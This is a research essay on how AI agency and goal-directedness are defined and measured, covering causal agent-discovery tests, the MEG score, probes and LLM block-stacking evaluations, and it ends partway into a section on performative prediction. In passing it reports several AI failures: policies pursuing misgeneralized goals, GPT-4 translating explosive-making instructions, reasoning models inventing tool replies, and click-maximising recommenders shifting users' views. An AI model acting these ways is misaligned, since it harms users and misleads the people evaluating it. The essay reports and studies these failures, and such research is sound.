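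In a comment on the Alignment Forum post, Kenton estimated that the work the algorithm must do grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow this way, but the algorithm may also have to try every combination of values for the variables it holds fixed, and each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations. His co-author Tom Everitt replied that practical algorithms were almost irrelevant, since the main value of the research was to clarify concepts.

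### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

The rock in the drainpipe fails the test because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The stream that carried it there is a harder case, since a wider opening would have caught a larger stone. Condition 2 helps here because a wider opening would still catch a larger stone even if a second pipe carried the water around the blockage, so that no stone affected the flow. Which stone gets caught depends on the opening and not on the stone's effect on the flow, so the sorting isn't an attempt to block it.

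If the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

They treat a frozen reinforcement-learning policy the same way. Retraining it in a changed environment would produce different behaviour, so the training process as a whole is an agent. The learned policy on its own generally isn't one, because after training it can't adapt when the effects of its actions change.

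In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the trained policy ignored it and went to the corner. The same pattern appeared in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. After training with the coin at the far right, the policy generally ran past a coin placed anywhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this kind of maze and traces the idea to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger.

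A raw success rate can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a policy trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that picked at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%.

More varied training changes the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level during training, and the policy learned to collect coins anywhere. This policy is also frozen, yet it turns towards the coin. Whether it has adapted depends on whether "policy" means its path through a level or its rule for turning input into actions. The path changes with the coin's position, which is part of the input, but the rule stays the same. If the game began to deduct points for coins without showing this on the screen, the policy would go on collecting them.

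Butlin, by contrast, counts a trained DQN as an agent even after its weights stop changing, because he asks whether learning from consequences explains the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the behaviour would still respond to new consequences. Their test avoids one odd result of his account, which gives different verdicts on DQN and the network that learned by copying its moves.

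Everitt described the thermostat as inheriting its agency from its designers. This helps explain why it seems purposeful, but almost any artefact inherits agency in this sense. A hammer would have a different shape if nails worked differently, which shows that toolmakers are agents. Judging whether a system "with its creation process" is an agent therefore partly means judging its creator.

### What a trained predictor adapts for

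A predictor can also pass the test. For example, in actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 3 for one action and 5 for another, and the actor takes the second. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the actual reward R.

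Kenton and colleagues treat the actor as a system that maximises Y, the critic's number for the chosen action. The critic maximises

W = −(R − Y)²

which is highest, at zero, when its prediction is exactly right.

Suppose the world changes and the second action earns only 1. If an experimenter holds the critic's numbers at 3 and 5, the actor still takes the second action, because its rule depends on those numbers and not directly on the world. If the critic can learn, it lowers its 5 to 1, and the actor switches. The first algorithm therefore finds an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule but not to the actor's.

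The second algorithm therefore labels both parts as agents, with different utilities. The critic's utility is its own accuracy. It scores zero for correctly predicting a reward of either 1 or 5, so its utility doesn't favour the larger reward. The same reasoning applies to the weather-forecasting model together with its training. If the weather stations had reported temperatures in Fahrenheit, training would have produced different outputs to match the measurements. This makes the forecaster and its training an agent with respect to accuracy, but it doesn't mean that they pursue sunny weather.

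So the causal definition doesn't by itself separate agents from passive predictors. Asking what a system adapts for is more informative. A system that adapts to bring about an outcome, such as a warm room or a repaired program, is an agent in the ordinary sense, while one that adapts only to predict more accurately is a predictor, at least as long as its outputs don't affect the things it predicts.

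Modelling only one part can hide this difference. The researcher Paul Christiano pointed out a plausible diagram of the actor-critic program in which the actor isn't an agent. Standard analysis of that diagram implies that the program isn't trying to influence the state of the world or the reward. Yet the actor and critic together clearly pursue reward, as a simpler graph that treats them as one agent shows. In the comments on the *Discovering Agents* post, Kenton said he expected merging variables this way to rarely change whether a system contains any agent, though it can change how many. He had no results on this yet.

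Recommender systems raise a similar problem. Designers worried that a system that maximises clicks might push people towards extreme views, because people with those views click more predictably. An earlier proposal rewarded the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The causal diagram for this design appeared to show no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such user models from past data. If people had reacted differently to recommended content, the data would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and the system's policy. The mechanised graph shows that the policy adapts to how recommendations change people, which the original diagram leaves out.

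### What the correctness theorem assumes

*Discovering Agents* contains a proof that the two algorithms together recover the true game graph if five assumptions hold:

1. Each group of connected decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, under every change of mechanism.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
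4. Only decisions have mechanisms that respond to others through terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

Two examples in the paper break assumption 1. In one, a robot helps a human with the same utility, and the second algorithm mistakes them for a single agent. In the other, one agent's decision affects another agent's utility but not its own, so the algorithm labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance events and misses that agent.

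Assumption 3 is hard to meet for systems that learn by trial and error. Ashby's ultrastable thermostat, which tries other wirings until the temperature is in range, seems to be a clear case of adaptation, since it would eventually cope with a heater that cools. But if an engineer disconnects the heater, the thermostat still tries wirings at random in a cold room and leaves them alone in a warm one. Its policy responds to the temperature even though its outputs have no effect, so the arrow fails condition 2 and the algorithm misses a decision that the informal definition would recognise.

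Assumption 2 is the most important limit. The theorem assumes a system made up of perfectly rational agents and shows that the algorithms identify them. It doesn't show that everything that passes the test is an agent, or that a real, imperfect agent will pass. The paper lists weaker conditions under which the algorithms still find a decision, but the algorithms may then mislabel other things as decisions too.

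The claims made outside the paper are somewhat more cautious. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's summary of the work, describes a process that "can help assess" whether a system contains an agent. The journal abstract, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Decisions and utilities exist only relative to the chosen variables, which is another form of dependence on a frame.

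### Making a system aware of the change

The test is fair only if the system can learn that its actions now have different effects. An experimenter can usually tell a person about the change, but with a mouse she has to repeat the trial many times until its behaviour settles. Measuring the mouse's policy exactly would take infinitely many trials.

If the mouse still goes right after all this, it may not care about the cheese, or it may not have noticed that the cheese moved. The experimenter could check which is true by making the cheese visible or its smell stronger, but each check assumes something about what the mouse can perceive.

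An engineer can give only some AI systems new information about the consequences of their actions without retraining them. R-Max keeps a table of what follows each action, and if the engineer edits the table, R-Max will choose different actions. DQN has no such table, so the engineer has to retrain it.

The researcher Ryan Carey raised a deeper objection in a comment on the *Discovering Agents* post. An action's effects come after the action, so they can't cause the choice that produced them. At most, a representation of those effects can. So anyone applying the test to a physical system has to decide what counts as the system's policy and as a representation of its influence. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

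Everitt agreed that the method needs a division between ordinary variables and mechanisms, and pointed to the paper's treatment of repeated games. If the same situation recurs many times, whatever stays constant within a round but can change between rounds is a mechanism. He said that a reflex reflects an "agentic decision by evolution", because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He also wanted to study what he called "proper agents", which can adapt without new evolution, design or training. Repetition gives a workable division for mice and game players, but it helps less with a system that faces a situation only once, such as a language model given an unusual request.

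### Telling a language model

Like the game-playing policies, the language model in the tool loop has frozen weights, but its prompt can describe the change. Suppose an engineer swaps two commands on the computer, so that "save" deletes a file and "delete" saves it, and explains the swap in the prompt. A capable model may well use "delete" to save its work.

To decide whether its policy has changed, let *c* be the text that describes how things work and *s* the current situation. The network computes an action

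*a* = f(*c*, *s*)

and the function f stays the same. But while *c* stays fixed, the rule that takes each situation to an action is f_c(*s*), and this rule changes when the text does. If the policy is f, the model fails the test just as DQN does. If the policy is f_c, it can pass.

The test can find agents only if some of what a system has observed counts as part of its policy. For the mouse, that part is stored in its brain, and for the language model it is stored in the prompt. The argument for treating f as the model's policy, that the weights are what training produced, would also exclude the mouse. Its brain could be described as one fixed function from everything it has ever perceived to what it does next, and on that description its policy never changes either. The conclusion about frozen game-playing policies therefore doesn't automatically apply to language models.

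The more permissive reading also has a problem, which is that a home thermostat could pass the test. Many thermostats have a switch between heating and cooling, and flipping it gives the thermostat the right rule for a heater that has started to cool the room instead. But the switch handles only one change, which the designer foresaw, and the person who flips it has already worked out the right response. The sentence about the swapped commands describes only what they do, so the model has to work out the response itself. A prompt that also told the model to use "delete" would be more like the switch.

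Researchers in this field generally count in-context adaptation as adaptation. In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues place language models at the highest of Dennett's four levels, which covers learning from others, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) base their notion of "functional agency" on Kenton's definition and hold that language models adapt to context but thermostats do not.

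However, Miehling and colleagues also require a model of how actions relate to outcomes, and they rate language models lower on this than self-driving cars. In their view, a car's software models what steering and braking will do, while a language model has only learned which responses tend to go with which prompts. They assert this without testing it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) likewise states that language-model agents mostly lack a model that predicts an action's effects before they carry it out. It adds that recent agents get one by prompting the language model to simulate the outcome. If that works, the language model can already make some of these predictions, and an agent may only lack a step that uses them before it acts.

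Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) applied a related test to GPT-4 in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They say that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow without her. To test a language model, they add a sentence to the prompt saying that an outcome is guaranteed, and check whether the meaning of the answer changes.

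In one test by Ward and colleagues, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple.

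In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions because it wanted the user to know how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the test went wrong because the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

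This problem affects every test that relies on the prompt. Moving the cheese changes one thing, but adding a sentence about the cheese can also change the prompt's topic and tone, and what the model infers about the user. The ambulance sentence, for example, might have changed the advice simply because paramedics would soon be there to deal with any harm from the aspirin. These demonstrations also used only a few prompts each, so they don't measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

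Condition 2 suggests a control for the example with the swapped commands. The experimenter could run the request many times with and without the sentence about the swap, then repeat both versions with another sentence saying that the disk is locked and neither command will do anything. If the model chooses commands for their effect on the file, the swap should matter much less when the disk is locked. If it matters just as much, the model is probably reacting to the wording.

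With the tool loop, the engineer can also run the test without telling the model about the change, by swapping what the two commands do and leaving the prompt alone. The model tries to save its work, lists the files, and finds that the file has gone. If it then tries the other command and uses it from then on, it has adapted to the change with its weights still frozen. The model that writes a single continuation can't do this, because it never sees what its output led to.

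## Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

The test in *Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents. A mouse that heads for the cheese on only four trials out of five is hard to place in either group. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure degrees of goal-directedness. Most start from Dennett's intentional stance and count behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that an observer can predict it better by assuming the system has a goal.

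### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that leads straight from what a system has observed to what it does next. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. Each assigns a probability to the behaviour that the observer saw. If the observer thinks beforehand that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

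P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

The term for devices is a weighted average over many rules, and the term for agents is a weighted average over many goals. A kind of explanation that could fit almost any behaviour therefore gets little support from fitting the behaviour observed, because most of its rules or goals predicted something else.

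The researchers tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanations had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device explanations could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) rules. Both kinds allowed for mistakes. The table gives −ln P(behaviour) for each, so a lower number means a better explanation.

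| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent explanation also scores better for the clumsy route, because that balloon was hard to reach at all. For the change of balloon, it scores better only because the researchers allowed goals to switch partway. Without that allowance, the agent explanation scored 92.1, which is worse than the device explanation.

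The 92% probability of a device in the last row is less informative than it looks, because neither explanation predicts random movement well and the method assumes that one of the two must be right. The result in the second row depends on which goals the researchers included. Their four goals did not include avoiding walls, which someone might see as the triangle's goal.

The choice of device rules matters just as much. They could in principle include every rule that a computer could carry out, with more weight on shorter rules. One of these would be a program that contains a goal and a method for planning towards it. This program would make the same predictions as the agent explanation and would be longer only by the length of the planning method. The evidence for an agent could then never exceed a fixed amount, however long the observer watched.

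*Agents and Devices* suggests avoiding this by penalising rules that take a long time to compute. But agent explanations aren't penalised for the time spent planning, so everything might look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The behaviour doesn't determine the right penalty, so they call the result a subjective probability.

### Eight steps to the right

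A smaller example shows how much can depend on a single missing rule. A mouse stands in the middle of a long corridor with cheese at the right-hand end, and takes eight steps, all to the right. Suppose that a mouse seeking cheese steps towards it 90% of the time, and that a mouse wandering at random does so 50% of the time. The probabilities of the eight steps are

seeking cheese: 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430

wandering: 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004

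If the observer considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand, the odds that the mouse is seeking cheese are now about 110 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

The observer then thinks of another device, "always go right", which also errs 10% of the time. It gives the eight steps the same probability as the cheese-seeking explanation, 0.430. If wandering's half of the prior probability is split equally between the two devices, the probability of an agent falls to 66%. Watching longer doesn't help, because the cheese-seeking and "always go right" explanations assign the same probability to every step. After 800 steps to the right, the probability of an agent would be 67%.

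If the cheese is moved to the left-hand end, "seek the cheese" and "always go right" predict different steps. Cheese-seeking gives a step to the left a probability of 0.9, while "always go right" gives it 0.1, so a single step to the left raises the probability that the mouse is an agent to about 95%. Keeping the coin at the far right in CoinRun made "get the coin" and "go right" hard to tell apart in the same way.

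Moving the cheese still doesn't exclude every device. The rule "go where the smell is stronger" also predicts a step to the right in the original corridor and a step to the left in the new one. To test that rule, the observer could build a maze in which the mouse has to walk away from the smell to reach the cheese. Each change to the environment rules out only some devices, so the strength of the evidence depends on the range of situations tested.

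### Scoring behaviour against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the device rules and tests the hypothesis that a system has a goal only against pure chance. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much that hypothesis improves an observer's predictions of the system's choices.

To make such predictions for imperfect agents, they consider every level of success that a policy could achieve. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, this policy chooses option *d* in situation *s* with probability

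π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where U is the utility and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β stands for skill. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy almost always picks the best option. The score of a system with policy π and N options is

MEG = max over β of E_π[log₂ π_β(D | S) − log₂(1/N)]

The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the system's actual choice D in situation S, and the second measures how well chance predicts it. For a series of decisions, the measure is the sum of the terms for each decision. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, and base 2 gives the same quantity in bits.

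If there are two options and one is always better, the best β makes the predicted frequency of the better option equal to the actual frequency *p*, and the formula becomes

MEG = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

| Share of choices that are the better option | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 1 |

The last row is surprising because a system that always takes the worse option scores as high as one that always takes the better option. A thermostat wired backwards therefore again scores as high as one wired correctly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that failing every time is no more likely to be an accident than succeeding every time. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance.

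The score also depends on how much the environment varies. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right scores 1 bit for seeking cheese. If the cheese is on the left half the time and the mouse can see where it is, always going right takes it to the cheese on only half the trials. No value of β then predicts its choices better than chance, so it scores 0.

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can calculate the score for each utility function in a set and take the highest. The set must exclude goals about the system's own actions, because any deterministic system perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. A better target for the model in the tool loop would be whether the program's tests pass.

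They also prove that an observer doesn't always have to wait for the final outcome. Suppose a model's choices are linked to Friday's software release only through the files on the disk tonight. The model's score for those files, under the best-fitting goal, must then be at least as high as its score for the release.

Unlike the causal test, MEG doesn't require anyone to label some variables as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues show that, because of these labels alone, the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in one diagram of a mouse but not in another diagram of essentially the same situation. However, MEG covers only situations that occur, so two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different places and get very different scores. Calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough.

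### Trying the score near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The best policy for a single goal square scored 37.8, in units of about 1.44 bits. When the researchers extended the goal to two, three and four squares, the best policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. An easier goal generally gives a lower score because more policies do well at it by accident, so success is weaker evidence that a system was pursuing it.

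The scores stayed between 32 and 36 when a program searched for the best-fitting goal instead of using the real one. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted it better. But the search can miss the best fit. For the single square, the goal it found scored only 34.3, less than the real goal's 37.8.

A policy that took a random action 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the real goal, which seems a harsh penalty for a few mistakes. The likely reason is that the measure is based on the assumption that an imperfect agent makes serious mistakes, such as stepping onto the cliff, much less often than minor ones, whereas this policy made both equally often. *Agents and Devices* assumes that a mistake is equally likely however serious it is, and its method would probably have given the same policy a higher score. So a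 score for imperfect behaviour partly reflects an assumption about which mistakes agents tend to make.

### Missing cheese, kinds of cheese and a second mouse

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a mouse in a grid with no cheese. No route leads to cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as a careful search. They conclude that, under the definition, any system is goal-directed towards anything it cannot affect. The formula instead gives a score of zero. When every policy does equally well, the most random policy at that level of success is to choose actions purely by chance, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict behaviour any better than chance. MacDermott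 and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any goal that a system cannot affect. It is also zero in two of Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases, a stone that craves cheese and a mouse that ends up in the same black hole whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate part of this reply by pointing out that zero is also the highest possible score in the empty grid, so all behaviours tie, including those of a mouse that badly wants cheese. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness. To get evidence about this mouse, an observer has to watch it in a grid that contains cheese.

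The objection about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. Each description can be made more specific without limit, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can tell such goals apart in general without first defining them precisely.

Experiments can distinguish many of these goals, however. Suppose that a mouse always chooses cheddar over an empty dish. "Cheddar" and "any cheese" both score 1 bit. The experimenter then offers a choice between cheddar and brie. If the mouse always takes the cheddar, "cheddar" scores 1 bit on these trials and "any cheese" scores 0, because both dishes satisfy it equally. If the mouse instead picks at random between cheddar and brie, and the two kinds of trial are equally common, "any cheese" averages 0.5 bits per trial across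 both kinds and "cheddar" averages 0.19.

No set of trials can rule out every more specific description of a goal, such as a preference for cheddar that ends next year. The same is true of people, yet we can still find out whether a guest eats meat. The observer has to decide which differences matter, and the experiment can then test for those.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it. They imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and the standard methods for calculating probabilities no longer apply. Game theory has methods for dealing with such loops, but the computation required grows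 exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

This difficulty comes partly from how they draw the diagram. A mouse can respond to another's move only after it has happened, so a diagram with separate variables for each moment has no loop. An observer can also hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat that mouse as part of the environment and score the other. The algorithms of MacDermott and colleagues only need to run policies and record the results, so they don't require an explicit causal model. The score would then apply only to a mouse with that particular companion. It could be misleadingly low for a mouse that bluffs, unless the observer watched long enough to see the bluff succeed. The objection about the resources required still applies to large groups whose members all adapt to one another.

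Rajcic and Søgaard instead recommend simulating many interacting agents and studying how features such as persistence arise, without assuming that each agent has an internal goal. This would supply the varied situations that simple tests lack. But an observer would still have to decide what counts as persistence and what an agent is persisting at, and so would still have to choose a grain of description.

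### Looking for goals inside the network

Researchers can also look inside the system with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. Activations are the values that the network's units take while it processes an input.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, begin with a definition based on random sampling. One way to generate a policy is to pick it at random from all possible policies. Another is to pick a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. If the reward is sparse, meaning that only a few states carry any, a good policy usually has to plan further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy is then a ratio:

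G(π) = P(π | more goal-directed sampling) / P(π | less goal-directed sampling)

Calculating these probabilities directly is usually impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate which method produced a policy. If both methods were equally common and the classifier assigns an 80% probability to the more goal-directed one, G is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They tested this on 10,000 small artificial problems with ten states and four actions. The best indicator of an optimised policy was that an agent following it rarely stayed in the same state.

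They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on mathematics problems. For some copies, the loss counted every token, and for others it counted only one random token. A probe trained on the activations could tell the two kinds apart, and it still worked on copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It also placed copies whose loss counted ten tokens between the two.

This result shows that a probe can detect how dense the training signal was, but the connection between density and goals is weak. A policy trained with a sparse reward in a maze learns to plan because the reward comes only after many moves. A loss on one random token of an existing text involves no such delay. The probe may therefore have detected a training difference unrelated to pursuing goals.

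Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different networks can pursue the same goal through very different internal processes, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse might be looking for cheese even though it represents only something yellow. Choosing examples to train the probe also requires researchers to decide beforehand which systems have the goal and how finely to describe it.

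To demonstrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. This result supports their warning about comparing separately trained networks, but it is weaker evidence about probes in general. Their probes used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's used activations from networks that all began as the same model. Sorting inputs into two classes is also a poor example of a goal, much like AlexNet's labelling of pictures.

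### Separating what a model can do from what it does

A low score on any of these measures can mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has towards a given goal:

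GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R_c is the result the model would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance. For example, suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and full use of the model's abilities would produce one of 17.3 cm. If the model's towers average 16.4 cm, its score is 1.4/2.3, or about 0.61. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow. For the stone said to crave cheese, all three results are equal, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined.

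Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a block of 8 cm that is 0.8 cm, and averaging four readings halves it. There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
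- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known heights into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Plan and execute: also build the two towers, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and 20% of status messages come with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

To estimate R_c, the researchers tested each ability separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a model that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks it judged highest. If the real model built lower towers than the simulated one, it was not fully using its ability to measure.

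They tested eight models in March and April 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that it is uncertain whether they fell short at all.

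Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. This can be sensible, because the task may not require the exact height of a block that is obviously short. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once, took three more readings of the two highest and built the best possible tower. But most models built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. In another run, the same model wrote that it should probably take several readings of each block, but it took only one of each and built a poor pair of towers.

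The score differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they carried out building instructions almost perfectly when tested on that alone, yet did no better than other models on the larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a test where a tower of 15 blocks kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up.

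A longer prompt can make a language model perform worse, which might have explained the shortfall. To check, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the subtasks one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the larger task, so length was not the whole explanation. Encouragement had only a limited effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

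A low score on this measure doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained these models to answer briefly and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what that training rewarded. Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt and acknowledge that other goals may compete with it. The method also assumes that the model knows how to combine the subtasks. The researchers found that models nearly always had the right general approach, though some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

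Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking and the shortfall may no longer hold. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes. The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model small enough for them to examine its activations. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

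On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the system's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% in open grids of all sizes and 66.6% in full mazes. The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which is evidence that the system wasn't following rules such as "always go right".

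Other grids contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and succeeded every time. It still picked up the key in 17% of runs where there was no door, and 75% of its non-optimal moves in those runs went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The trials without a door help distinguish "reach the goal" from the more specific "reach the goal and collect keys", since both fit the model's behaviour equally well when every key opens a door.

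The probes tested whether the model's activations contained a map of the grid. Before the model began to reason, a probe could identify the contents of about 70% of squares. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39% of squares on grids where the more flexible probe identified 76%. After the model had finished reasoning, the map was harder to recover, but a probe could predict the model's next move correctly 66% of the time, up from 42% before reasoning. A random guess would be correct 25% of the time.

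This lets researchers judge a move by the model's own picture of the grid. A mouse is still seeking cheese if it goes to the wrong corner because it remembers cheese there. On average, 58% of the model's non-optimal moves would have been optimal if the map the probe recovered had been correct. Some of these matches must be luck, because in an open grid two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did, probably because the probe's map was blurred.

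Arghal and colleagues had more success than Rajcic and Søgaard in reading task information from inside a network, but their question was easier because they already knew the goal. They had put it in the prompt and trained the probe to find that square, so their method would not reveal a goal that nobody had thought to look for.

Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. To test whether the model did, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a run in which the goal or the starting point was elsewhere. If the model chose its moves from the information at the places where the probe read it, replacing the activations there should have changed the moves, but doing so in a single layer didn't. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token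 just before the model's answer.

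## Passive predictors, and when prediction becomes steering

Unlike weather forecasts, some predictions influence the outcome they are about. If a newspaper reports that a bank's customers will probably rush to withdraw their savings, some readers will hurry to withdraw theirs, which can help to cause a bank run. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Credit scoring is one of its examples. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

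Most theory about how to reward forecasters ignores this possibility. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper that explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Without that assumption, a system that only makes predictions can still affect the world, whether or not it is pursuing a goal.

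### A forecast that raises the risk

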